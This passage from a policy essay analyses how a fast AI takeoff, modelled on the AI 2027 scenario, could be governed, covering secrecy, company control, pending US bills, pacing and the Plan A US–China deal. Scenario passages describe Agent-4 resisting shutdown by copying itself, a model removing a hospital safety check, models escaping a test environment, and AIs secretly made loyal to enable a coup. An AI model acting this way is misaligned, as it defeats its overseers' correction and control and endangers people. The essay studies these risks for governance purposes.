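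Congress might not make much use of a year's notice. The President could veto a law he disliked, and an announcement about coding might not alarm people the way an attack or a market crash does. AI 2027 offers limited evidence on this, because the public knows about Agent-4 after the October leak. The leak leads to the creation of the Oversight Committee and, in the slowdown ending, helps change its vote, but Congress still doesn't join the insiders in deciding. It is hard to say whether earlier notice would change that. I think Congress could plausibly set one or two simple limits, such as a ban on using a model that fails a test, but not supervise in detail.

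The Manhattan Project is a precedent for a long project that stayed secret. The US Army ran it from 1942 to 1945 with more than 100,000 workers, hid its cost in other parts of the budget, and told only a handful of congressional leaders. Harry Truman learned the details only after he became President in April 1945. That June, a committee of eight men advised him to use the atomic bomb against Japan without warning. Congress had time to debate the bomb during those three years, but hardly any of its members knew it was being built.

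The secrecy ended with the bombing of Hiroshima in August 1945. Within a year Congress had rejected a bill that gave the military a large role and passed another that moved atomic energy from the Army to a civilian commission. This suggests that secrecy had kept Congress out, but it also supports the argument that time is too short. If Congress took as long to design an institution for AI, it would finish at about the end of a one-year takeoff, even if it had known everything from the first day.

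A five-year takeoff would also be harder to keep secret. A short takeoff doesn't create secrecy, but it can end before the secrecy breaks down. Over five years, OpenBrain's competitors, who are three to nine months behind, would probably discover most of the same things themselves, and employees would leave and talk. Any five-year period also includes a presidential election and at least two congressional ones, and new officials would need briefings. The thirteen months from March 2027 include no federal general election.

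### What the fear of China changes

OpenBrain's leaders refuse to suspend Agent-4 in September partly because DeepCent is only two months behind. If DeepCent were two years behind, OpenBrain could stop for six months and lose little, and Congress could use those months. Rivalry therefore affects what the insiders choose more than who they are, but it also creates part of the time pressure, because how long a takeoff lasts depends on whether anyone is willing to slow it down.

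Rivalry is also the usual argument for secrecy, but in AI 2027 secrecy works badly against China. According to Kokotajlo and colleagues, China learns what Agent-3 can do and how it works, and hears about the plans for Agent-4, before it loses its last spy. By August 2027 the Chinese government therefore knows more about OpenBrain's research than Congress does. During the Manhattan Project, Soviet spies likewise knew far more about the bomb than most American legislators did.

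Real companies feel similar pressure from one another. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads Anthropic's October filing for a stock market listing as a plan to have AI improve AI, with a warning that the business will lose to rivals if this fails. On Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic will accept embedded evaluators even if other companies don't, but wants any further measures to control the pace of frontier AI development to apply to the whole industry. A company that thinks this way could want a slower takeoff without starting one itself.

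### Three companies instead of one

Steven Veld, a researcher who worked with the AI Futures Project, wrote a scenario that keeps AI 2027's dates but changes the number of leading companies. In it, two American competitors, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs, are only a month behind OpenBrain at the start of 2027.

Competition pushes the companies to release their best models early. In the spring, a NeuroMorph model updates the software that dispenses drugs in a hospital network and removes a safety check to speed up the software. Four patients die, and the company finds that the model had detected the danger. Congress then passes a long-debated bill that makes the companies hand over their leading models to the Department of Energy for testing. In October, after the Agent-4 memo leaks, the President orders OpenBrain's and Elaris's models to test each other. The public gets a redacted report, and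 some congressional committees get the full one. The results are ambiguous, but the President has Agent-4 shut down.

Congress passes a law on AI testing by June and sees important evidence in October. On the same timetable in AI 2027, it has little but subpoenas. The wider distribution of power doesn't last, though. In November the President uses the Defense Production Act to sell most of OpenBrain's computing power to Elaris, and, as in AI 2027, the White House sets up an Oversight Committee. Close allies later get seats with votes on a few major questions.

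Veld's scenario shows that a fast takeoff with more participants is conceivable, but not that having more companies would cause one. Veld also assumes that the government reacts somewhat more competently and that alignment is slightly easier, and invents the deaths that prompt the law. Sharing power more widely doesn't make the world safe, either. In Veld's story, Agent-4 resists its shutdown by spreading copies of itself, more than a dozen governments begin to use it, and Iran attacks a data center.

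Lifland made similar points on AXRP. He expects a close race to narrow the gap between the AI companies have internally and what the public can see. Power would probably be less concentrated, because different organizations would write the rules for different AIs and could check one another. But companies that distrust each other might also race harder. He also thinks a company the government favored could probably crush the others, even without a large lead in capability. Governments do treat AI companies differently, as the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows.

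### What a small committee can do well

There are good reasons to give some of these decisions to a small group. Its members can look at classified evidence about Agent-4 and China without publishing it, and they can meet the same day. The committee in the slowdown ending also includes the President, who, unlike the members of a company's board, was elected by voters.

Speed of this kind can be useful. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) describes a system that American intelligence agencies introduced in 1959 for urgent warnings. In its first year, it cut the time for critical intelligence to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. A warning that an AI is trying to escape would need to be passed on just as quickly.

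A small group can also reconsider its first choice. During the Cuban missile crisis, President Kennedy met in secret with about a dozen advisers. Many of them at first favored an air strike on the missile sites, but after several days of argument they moved toward a naval blockade, which carried less risk of immediate war. A public debate might have made it harder for them to change their minds.

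In the Cuban missile crisis, Kennedy's advisers relied on aerial photographs that human analysts had interpreted, but OpenBrain's committee has to judge an AI largely from evidence that other AIs produce. In the race ending, its members rely on Agent-5 for information about Agent-5. They can act as quickly on bad information as on good, and people outside can't correct them because they never see the evidence.

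The committee also has few internal obstacles. An ordinary law needs approval from the House, the Senate and usually the President, but the first committee can act with six votes and no outside approval. A dissenting member can leak or resign but can't stop the work.

These weaknesses come more from how the committee gets its power than from its size. Hastings-Woodhouse also wants a board to oversee a government-run AI project, but Congress would give it binding authority by law, and its members would be experts qualified to assess the risks. OpenBrain's committee gets its authority from an amended contract, and many of its members run the companies it oversees. A board established by law could be just as small and still be accountable to someone outside it.

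### How one person could seize power

This small group could also shrink further. In an appendix on power grabs, Kokotajlo and colleagues describe two ways someone could use superintelligent AI to take over a country. The first is a military coup, which becomes possible once drones and robots are stronger than human soldiers, because whoever the AIs obey then has the stronger army. The second is political. A leader could replace subordinates with loyal AIs, get better strategic advice than any opponent, and perhaps arrange for opponents' AIs to give them subtly bad advice. Elections might continue, but the AIs would either fake the results or manipulate voters well enough to make faking them unnecessary.

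Both ways require control of the AIs, which a person could get secretly or openly. A few executives and security staff could secretly train an AI to be loyal to them and to build the same loyalty into its successors. A President or chief executive could instead openly use their official position to claim the top of the chain of command. The open method can lead to the secret one, because a chief executive whose orders an AI must follow can order it to make the next AI secretly loyal. Kokotajlo and colleagues think this would probably be legal.

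The short time lets each side excuse a power grab as self-defense. In the story, some committee members tell themselves that they must act before the President makes the AIs loyal to him. The President could reason that nobody elected the chief executive who controls the AIs, so he should take over now and settle the details later.

Forethought researchers Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar made a fuller version of the argument in 2025. People who seize power have always needed help from soldiers, officials and other supporters, any of whom might refuse. AI could remove that need. The researchers emphasize three dangers: AIs that are loyal to one leader, loyalties that nobody else can detect, and a small group's exclusive access to AIs that are very good at strategy, hacking or weapons design.

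They propose safeguards that closely match these dangers. AIs should have firm rules against helping with coups, independent experts should examine them for hidden loyalties, and several institutions should have access to the strongest capabilities. Kokotajlo and colleagues suggest much the same, and would also train military AIs to obey their best interpretation of the law, or to stay out of a constitutional crisis and leave it to human soldiers.

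One weakness of the proposals is that the people who would have to adopt them include the people they are meant to restrain. Wider access makes a coup harder but theft and misuse easier. "Obey the law" is a vague instruction when the two sides in a crisis disagree about what the law is. A coup would also be risky for the plotter. Few people could know about the plan and watch the AIs that carried it out, so the attempt could end with misaligned AIs in power instead of the plotter.

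None of this requires a one-year takeoff. A patient executive could build a secret loyalty into an AI over five years. But a fast takeoff gives whoever is ahead a much larger advantage. Alexander points out in *My Takeaways From AI 2027* that the best freely available AIs are a year or two behind the leading companies' models, so if the takeoff takes about that long, people outside those companies have only AIs from before it began. Kokotajlo and colleagues think that late in the slowdown ending, Congress could do little if all the AIs opposed it, and would have real influence only if the committee was split.

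### Who controls the companies in late 2026

The leading American companies have several different structures above their management, and voters have no part in choosing the people in any of them.

| Company | Who chooses the board | Who else has a hold on it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A trust chooses the majority; the founders' share carries 50.1% of the vote on the rest | Founders and employees together can overrule the trust |
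| OpenAI | The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation | The attorneys general of California and Delaware, through a 2025 agreement |
| Google DeepMind | It is part of Alphabet, whose shareholders elect Alphabet's board | Larry Page and Sergey Brin, who have long held most of the votes |

Anthropic has the most unusual structure. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the Long-Term Benefit Trust will elect and remove a majority of the directors, and the trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in the company. A company owned by the seven founders will hold a single share with 50.1% of the votes on most other matters, so ordinary shareholders can't outvote the founders.

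Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that if most of the founders can't agree on how to use the share, its votes follow those of the public shareholders. The share disappears once the holding company has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. The trust has no end date. Four of its five seats are filled, and the trustees include the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke and Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank.

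The trust is a real but limited check. It chooses directors, so it can affect a decision about a particular model only indirectly. Mowshowitz thinks it looks like a good governance body, not an AI safety body, and notes that the founders can overrule it with the employees' support. Its majority can also lapse. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (2026), by the pseudonymous writer loops, the trust had four of the seven board seats in early October, before the planned listing, but one of the four was vacant. That left three directors on each side and gave the chief executive the deciding vote in a tie. The agreement that governs the trust is not public.

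OpenAI also has a nonprofit with a public mission above a for-profit company, as Fortune (2026) notes. In October 2025 the attorneys general of California and Delaware let OpenAI restructure on condition that the nonprofit kept control. The nonprofit's safety committee can block a model's release. That power may matter less in a takeoff, when the important models stay inside the company. One critic told Fortune that OpenAI might ask the attorneys general to loosen the agreement if it got in the way of a stock market listing.

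Google DeepMind has no comparable trust or nonprofit. It spent years negotiating with Google for more legal independence, but the talks failed in 2021.

Formal power can also be used quickly, but it is limited if employees won't cooperate. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, without warning. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and Altman was back within five days. Employee opposition also leads the White House in AI 2027 to give up its plan to replace OpenBrain's chief executive.

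### How much an outsider can check

The American government's access to unreleased models has depended largely on the companies' consent. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let the government's AI Safety Institute, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, test major new models before and after release. A model that a company kept for its own research might never be tested under these agreements. In AI 2027, Britain's agreement with OpenBrain has the same gap.

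President Biden's 2023 executive order required companies to report on the training and safety testing of their largest models. According to Hastings-Woodhouse, the order didn't require them to run particular tests or report particular capabilities, and the government withdrew it in January 2025. California now requires large developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, which is closer to the oversight a takeoff would need. But the quality of these summaries depends on the companies' own assessments. The draft SAFE AI Act would go further by putting government evaluators inside the companies.

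METR's *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026) shows what an outside expert can find out when a company cooperates. Anthropic had concluded that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. METR's best guess was that this was right, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do such harm and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. METR called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". It was also not confident that its own methods would detect a higher risk.

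METR saw examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, and these examples made the company's monitoring look weaker than the public evidence suggested. This supports the view that secrecy is a problem in its own right, even with a company that invites criticism.

The review also shows where speed matters. METR was reassured mainly by the model's limited capability, which a takeoff would remove. METR also published its review about three months after the date of the risk assessment. In September 2027 of the scenario, overall AI progress is 25 times faster than normal, so three months bring more than six years of ordinary progress, and the company would have replaced the model by the time such a review came out.

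### How much the short time explains

One way to isolate the effect of speed is to calculate what share of a longer takeoff the same delay would use up.

| Delay | Share of a 13-month takeoff | Share of a five-year takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| 13 days to pass an emergency law, as in 2008 | 3% | 1% |
| 55 days for a Supreme Court ruling, as in 1952 | 14% | 3% |
| 2-month lead over a rival | 15% | 3% |
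| 3 months for an outside review | 23% | 5% |
| 7 months before the public finds out | 54% | 12% |
| 1 year to set up a new agency | 92% | 20% |

Progress is faster near the end of a takeoff, so more happens during a late delay than these shares suggest. Even so, either takeoff leaves plenty of time for an emergency law or a court ruling. Speed alone doesn't explain why Congress never votes on whether to stop Agent-4, or why no judge hears a case about it. Congress and the courts can't act on what they don't know, the President and OpenBrain would rather continue, and the companies with the best grounds to sue make a deal instead.

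Speed explains much more about why slower institutions have little part in the choice. In a one-year takeoff, a new agency would barely open before the end, voters might get no election, and outside reviewers would always be studying an old model. Speed also makes secrecy far more damaging. Seven months of secrecy would leave everyone else more than four years to respond in a five-year takeoff, but only six months in a thirteen-month one.

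I therefore think that so few people decide before the October 2027 leak mainly because of secrecy and OpenBrain's control of the computers, with rivalry as the main excuse for both. After the leak, the lack of time matters much more, because outsiders know about the danger but have only a few months to build anything that could deal with it.

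## Can the choices be made beforehand, or the year be lengthened?

Legislators could make some of the takeoff's main choices before it begins, and governments could agree to spread it over many years. As of December 2026 they have done neither. No American law limits the capability of AI that a company builds for its own research. The most detailed plan for a longer takeoff depends on a deal between the United States and China that goes far beyond anything the two governments have announced.

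### Four proposals for transparency

In October 2024, six months before AI 2027 came out, Kokotajlo published *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development* in *Time* with Dean Ball, a policy analyst who is wary of most AI regulation and later worked in the Trump White House. They proposed that AI companies disclose new capabilities, publish the goals and rules they train their models to follow, publish safety cases, and protect employees who report dangers. These measures would not limit what a company could build, but they would let outsiders know about it in advance.

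California has enacted parts of this in a frontier AI statute that took effect in January 2026. A similar New York statute takes effect in January 2027.

| Proposal of 2024 | California's law | What outsiders in AI 2027 would still miss |
|---|---|---|
| Disclose new capabilities | Public report when a company releases a model; summaries of risks from internal use go to the state, normally every three months | Agent-3 and Agent-4, while they stay in-house |
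| Publish the AI's goals and rules | Not required | A change to the Spec |
| Publish safety cases | Public plan for managing catastrophic risks | The argument for keeping Agent-4 running |
| Protect whistleblowers | Protection for safety staff who report to officials or managers | The memo leaked to the *New York Times* |

These duties leave every decision with the company. A release, a serious incident or a scheduled date triggers them, and the scheduled dates are months apart. If OpenBrain sent California a summary in September 2027, when it finished Agent-4, the next could come in December, the month ASI arrives in the race ending.

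Disclosure also doesn't force anyone to stop. In the race ending, the committee votes to continue weeks after the public learns about Agent-4. But stronger measures need disclosure first, because a regulator can't enforce a limit on an AI it has never heard of. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* points out that states kept passing AI laws even though the Trump administration regards much AI regulation as an obstacle to winning the race with China.

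### Three bills and an 18-month wait

Congress began to consider going further in 2026. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, describes a week in June that brought a White House executive order, a bipartisan draft from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, and a proposal from OpenAI. OpenAI's *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026) proposes building a national framework on the state laws and making the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) the main federal institution for frontier safety.

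By early December, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet*. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models.

| Bill | Status in December 2026 | Distinctive feature | Weakness in a takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Rep. Trahan) | Revised, not law | Relies on the regulator's evaluations and power to block | No binding federal safety standards |
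| MONITOR Act (Sen. Adam Schiff) | Proposed, not law | Approval before a company releases an advanced model | OpenBrain keeps Agent-3 and Agent-4 in-house |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft with one Republican backer | Government evaluators inside companies; possible limits on how fast capabilities grow | Most measures start after 18 months |

None of the three would override stronger state laws. ARI's *The path for federal frontier AI governance* similarly argues that a weak federal law should leave state rules on frontier AI in place, and that even a strong one should override only the state rules that cover the same narrow subjects.

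The SAFE AI Act fits a takeoff best, because its evaluators could see models that a company never releases. But if it became law in January 2027, most of its measures would start 18 months later, in July 2028. That wait is longer than the whole forecast takeoff, and it would end three months after the supplement's median date for ASI. Congress would have to either pass a law like this well before anyone builds a superhuman coder, or first create the staff and the powers to gather information. *Radical Optionality* argues for the second course, on the grounds that if governments take the possibility of transformative AI seriously, almost anything that slightly improves the odds is worth its cost.

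All three bills would place the regulator in the executive branch, under a Commerce Secretary whom the President can dismiss. The President's administration would apply the terms Congress set, and a President may decline to enforce them. This is the most serious weakness of rules made in advance. In April 2024, for example, Congress gave TikTok's Chinese owner nine months to sell the app's American business or face a ban. The Supreme Court upheld the law on 17 January 2025. Three days later President Trump told the Justice Department not to enforce it, and he kept extending the delay for about a year.

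A law can partly guard against this by letting other people enforce it. The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, so some disputes could reach a judge without the regulator's help. A precise rule would also be easier for courts to apply, since a judge could decide within weeks whether OpenBrain had used a model that failed a required test.

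### What it would mean to "pace" AI

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) names Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, among the signers. The signers want companies to be able to slow down later, but don't ask any company to do so now. They want a neutral party to check that every company has slowed down, since one that stopped alone would lose ground to less cautious rivals.

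The statement leaves open when a slowdown should begin and who would order it. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, tried to fill these gaps in a report on the statement. IFP finds good evidence that companies are automating their research. Leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic expect to automate all of it by 2028, and a simple METR forecast has AI doing more than 99% of the tasks by 2032. IFP is less sure of the effect, because full automation might only keep progress on its present trend. It adds that "pacing" is a vague word and that slowing progress could delay new medicines and economic growth.

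In August, Anthropic's tests showed its Mythos models above the earlier trend, while Epoch AI's tests showed no recent acceleration. In November, METR estimated that the pace at Anthropic had doubled, which has weakened IFP's doubt about acceleration.

IFP proposes a conditional rule. Analysts would specify which kinds of automated research are likely to pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. If a company crossed a threshold, the government would encourage it to move chips and staff from that research to safety work or to useful applications of existing AI. People who disagree about how fast AI will improve could all accept this rule, since those who expect no intelligence explosion also expect the rule never to take effect.

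IFP's 23 recommendations are preparatory, and for now they would give nobody the power to stop research. They include a budget of at least $84 million a year for CAISI, which would write guidelines for managing rapid gains in capability. IFP also recommends a national transparency law covering incidents, whistleblowers and the rules that models follow.

### Thresholds that are hard to measure

OpenAI already has a rule of this kind. It has pledged to pause development if a model reaches the "critical" tier of its safety policy, until it can build better controls. In July it disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Nolan reports that several outside experts thought this might have reached the critical tier. OpenAI did not confirm whether it had, although it shut down the unreleased model involved. If a company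 judges for itself whether its models have reached a threshold, the threshold does little to move the decision outside the company.

A government test would be more independent, but a fast takeoff might leave no time between crossing a threshold and needing the rule it triggers. Kokotajlo and Lifland give a 15% chance that the first superhuman coder is already a superhuman AI researcher. In that case, a rule triggered by the second milestone could take effect on the day the company reached both. A lower threshold would give more warning but also more false alarms.

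In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) propose regulating large developers instead of particular models or uses, which would avoid part of the problem. It is much easier to establish that a company is large than that its newest AI is dangerous, and the duties would apply before the dangerous model existed. This works well for inspections and disclosure, but a limit on capabilities would still require some way to measure them.

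*How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) takes on that harder task. Pacing here means controlling when AIs above a specified capability level are developed, either in one country or internationally. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues put together their proposals for the United States in less than a week and call them tentative. One way to pace development is to limit the computing power available for it. The AI Futures Project changed its forecasting model in August to estimate the effects of such limits.

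The takeoff supplement's figure of 40% research speed with a tenth of the compute gives a cruder estimate. A company restricted to a tenth of its compute throughout would take about 2.7 years to complete a takeoff that would otherwise take thirteen months. If research slowed in proportion to compute, the takeoff would last almost eleven years. The 2.7-year estimate is probably too short because it ignores the chips needed to run the AI researchers themselves. Either length would leave time for a new agency to open and for reviewers to examine a model before its successor replaced it.

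The obvious objection to a country slowing down alone is that China would overtake it. Lifland and colleagues reply that China would slow down as well, because its companies learn from the outputs of American models and the methods they could steal would be less advanced. That is plausible while China is mainly following, but less reassuring once the two countries are close. In August the team put the gap between the best American and Chinese models at about seven months, which is too short for a delay of several years. IFP proposes widening the gap with tighter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment. The AI Futures Project makes the more ambitious proposal that both countries slow down together.

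### Plan A

In July 2026, the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040*, usually called Plan A, a scenario showing what the group thinks governments should do. In the scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race, and superintelligence arrives in 2040. Without the deal, it would have arrived in 2030, according to the group's launch post, so the deal adds a decade that includes three US presidential elections.

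In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the text, explains that a series of alarming AI releases convinces the President that the government has lost control of events. The President offers China the deal, and China accepts because it shares the fear and prefers a tie to losing. No measured threshold triggers the deal, so it depends on both leaders becoming frightened enough at about the same time.

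The two countries first take joint control of the supply of new AI chips. They trace existing chips through sales records and move them to licensed data centers that each side can inspect. Companies such as OpenAI and DeepSeek keep training and selling AIs there, below a capability ceiling that both governments raise together. In the mid-2030s, they hold the ceiling at about the level of the most brilliant humans and have those AIs work on alignment.

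The plan described in Rodriguez and Cox's *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026) would lengthen the takeoff mainly by removing the fast feedback that drives it. It would prohibit rapid intelligence explosions driven by automated research, so most of the remaining progress would come from larger training runs. Those runs need more chips, and factories can't double their output every few weeks the way a software intelligence explosion might double efficiency.

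All research would also be public. Kokotajlo told Axios that companies should reveal "everything but the model weights", the numbers that make up a trained AI. In *Total research transparency would be nice*, Cotra (2026) calls this openness the plan's main way of deciding what to regulate. Roughly speaking, anyone could see what a company's own researchers see and repeat their experiments. If either government disliked some of the research, the two would discuss it and perhaps ban it.

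Formal power goes to the Consortium, through which the two governments run the deal. It controls the chips and the ceiling and decides which algorithms are too dangerous to use. Other countries receive access to the AIs and a share of the wealth, but Alexander describes them as observers who sort of vote and sort of don't. From about 2040, AIs that everyone is confident are aligned get the final say over matters such as nuclear weapons, while human governments continue to make policy.

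Congress has no comparable role in Alexander's account, where a "hypothetical wise statesman president" makes the offer. The deal's legal form would therefore matter a lot, because two thirds of the Senate would have to approve a treaty, but a President could sign an executive agreement alone and a successor could abandon it just as easily.

### Cheating and collapse

Alexander reports the plan's estimates that 98.5% of existing chips would be found and that a secret project using the rest would need more than a decade to become dangerous. The supplement's figures are consistent with this but very uncertain. With 1.5% of the compute, a thirteen-month takeoff would last about six years if research slowed as little as the supplement assumes, and about seventy if it slowed in proportion to compute. A secret project could also read everyone else's published research, which would speed it up.

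The inspection technology isn't ready. Alexander expects it to take one or two years. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, is less optimistic, noting that the project's own assessment lists core work on inspection and large-scale monitoring that is behind schedule or hasn't started. A slowdown might not have to wait for this technology. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes sending American and Chinese inspectors into the companies, with access to their buildings, internal messages, code and records of computer use. Each government would then have to let its rival's inspectors read its leading companies' secrets.

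A more serious danger is that the deal could collapse after several years. During the 2030s, countries would accumulate chips and algorithms they had agreed not to use. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* argues that a race at that point would be much faster and riskier than if there had been no deal. Someone who thinks the present race is almost certain to end in extinction would lose little by trying the plan. But if compute bottlenecks would otherwise have prevented a software intelligence explosion, the plan, which is meant to prevent one, could cause it.

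The plan's answer is mutually assured compute destruction, under which each country can destroy the other's AI chips if the deal breaks down, so neither expects to win a sudden race. This may deter deliberate cheating, but it is a poor way to settle an honest disagreement over whether an experiment is safe. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* criticizes the plan for having no proper procedure for resolving such disputes before someone threatens to destroy the other side's chips.

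Other critics find the plan too permissive. In the AI Futures Project's online discussion of the scenario, one reader wanted to ban researchers from sharing new discoveries, because someone might find an algorithm that needs few chips. One of the authors replied that such secrecy would probably make it harder for the public to judge the risks. Another commenter objected that both governments would still know the algorithm and could run it secretly. Someone else preferred to restrict the supply of chips and let algorithms improve, and guessed that in many cases this alone would gain 15 to 30 years.

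### The price of delay and the power of regulators

A decade's delay could lead to many deaths if superintelligence would have cured major diseases sooner. Alexander replies that Plan A still allows very fast progress, with a cure for cancer by 2035 and economies that more than double in a year. These numbers are speculative, but AIs as good as the best human scientists could do a great deal of medical research without being superintelligent. He also doesn't want to wait too long, because agreements tend not to last. The last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals expired in 2026, and the nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years.

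Regulators who could stop AI research would have great power. One of IFP's five tests for any policy is that it must not create an apparatus that officials are likely to misuse. But the US government already exercises such power with little law to guide it. Nolan reports that in the summer of 2026 Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and officials made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6, both with few rules and little transparency. Published thresholds and a right of appeal would probably restrain an administration more than the present arrangement.

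That reply is weaker for Plan A, which would let two governments control almost all of the world's advanced chips. Each could check the other, and open research would let outsiders criticize both, but a company or a small country would have nowhere else to go if the two agreed. The controls need not extend to people's homes at first. According to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, the plan would consider restricting consumer chips only if production seemed likely to grow to about twice its current level.

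### Which causes the remedies reach

| Remedy | Short time | Secrecy | Rivalry | Company control of the computers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State transparency laws | No | Partly | No | No |
| SAFE AI Act, if in force before the takeoff | Possibly, through limits on capability growth | Yes, toward officials | No | Partly |
| Pacing in the United States alone | Yes, while the lead lasts | Only with disclosure rules | Could make it worse | Partly |
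| Plan A | Yes | Yes | Yes, while the deal holds | Partly, through joint control of chips |

Plan A is the only remedy that addresses all four causes, but it also needs the most agreement. Congress could act on secrecy and company control without China's agreement, by putting evaluators inside the companies and writing a simple rule for what happens when a model fails their tests. If it did so before the first superhuman coder was built, OpenBrain's leaders could not keep Agent-4 running in September 2027 merely because they found the evidence circumstantial. But a regulator in the Commerce Department would still answer to the President, so the law could leave the final choice with him unless Congress made the regulator independent.
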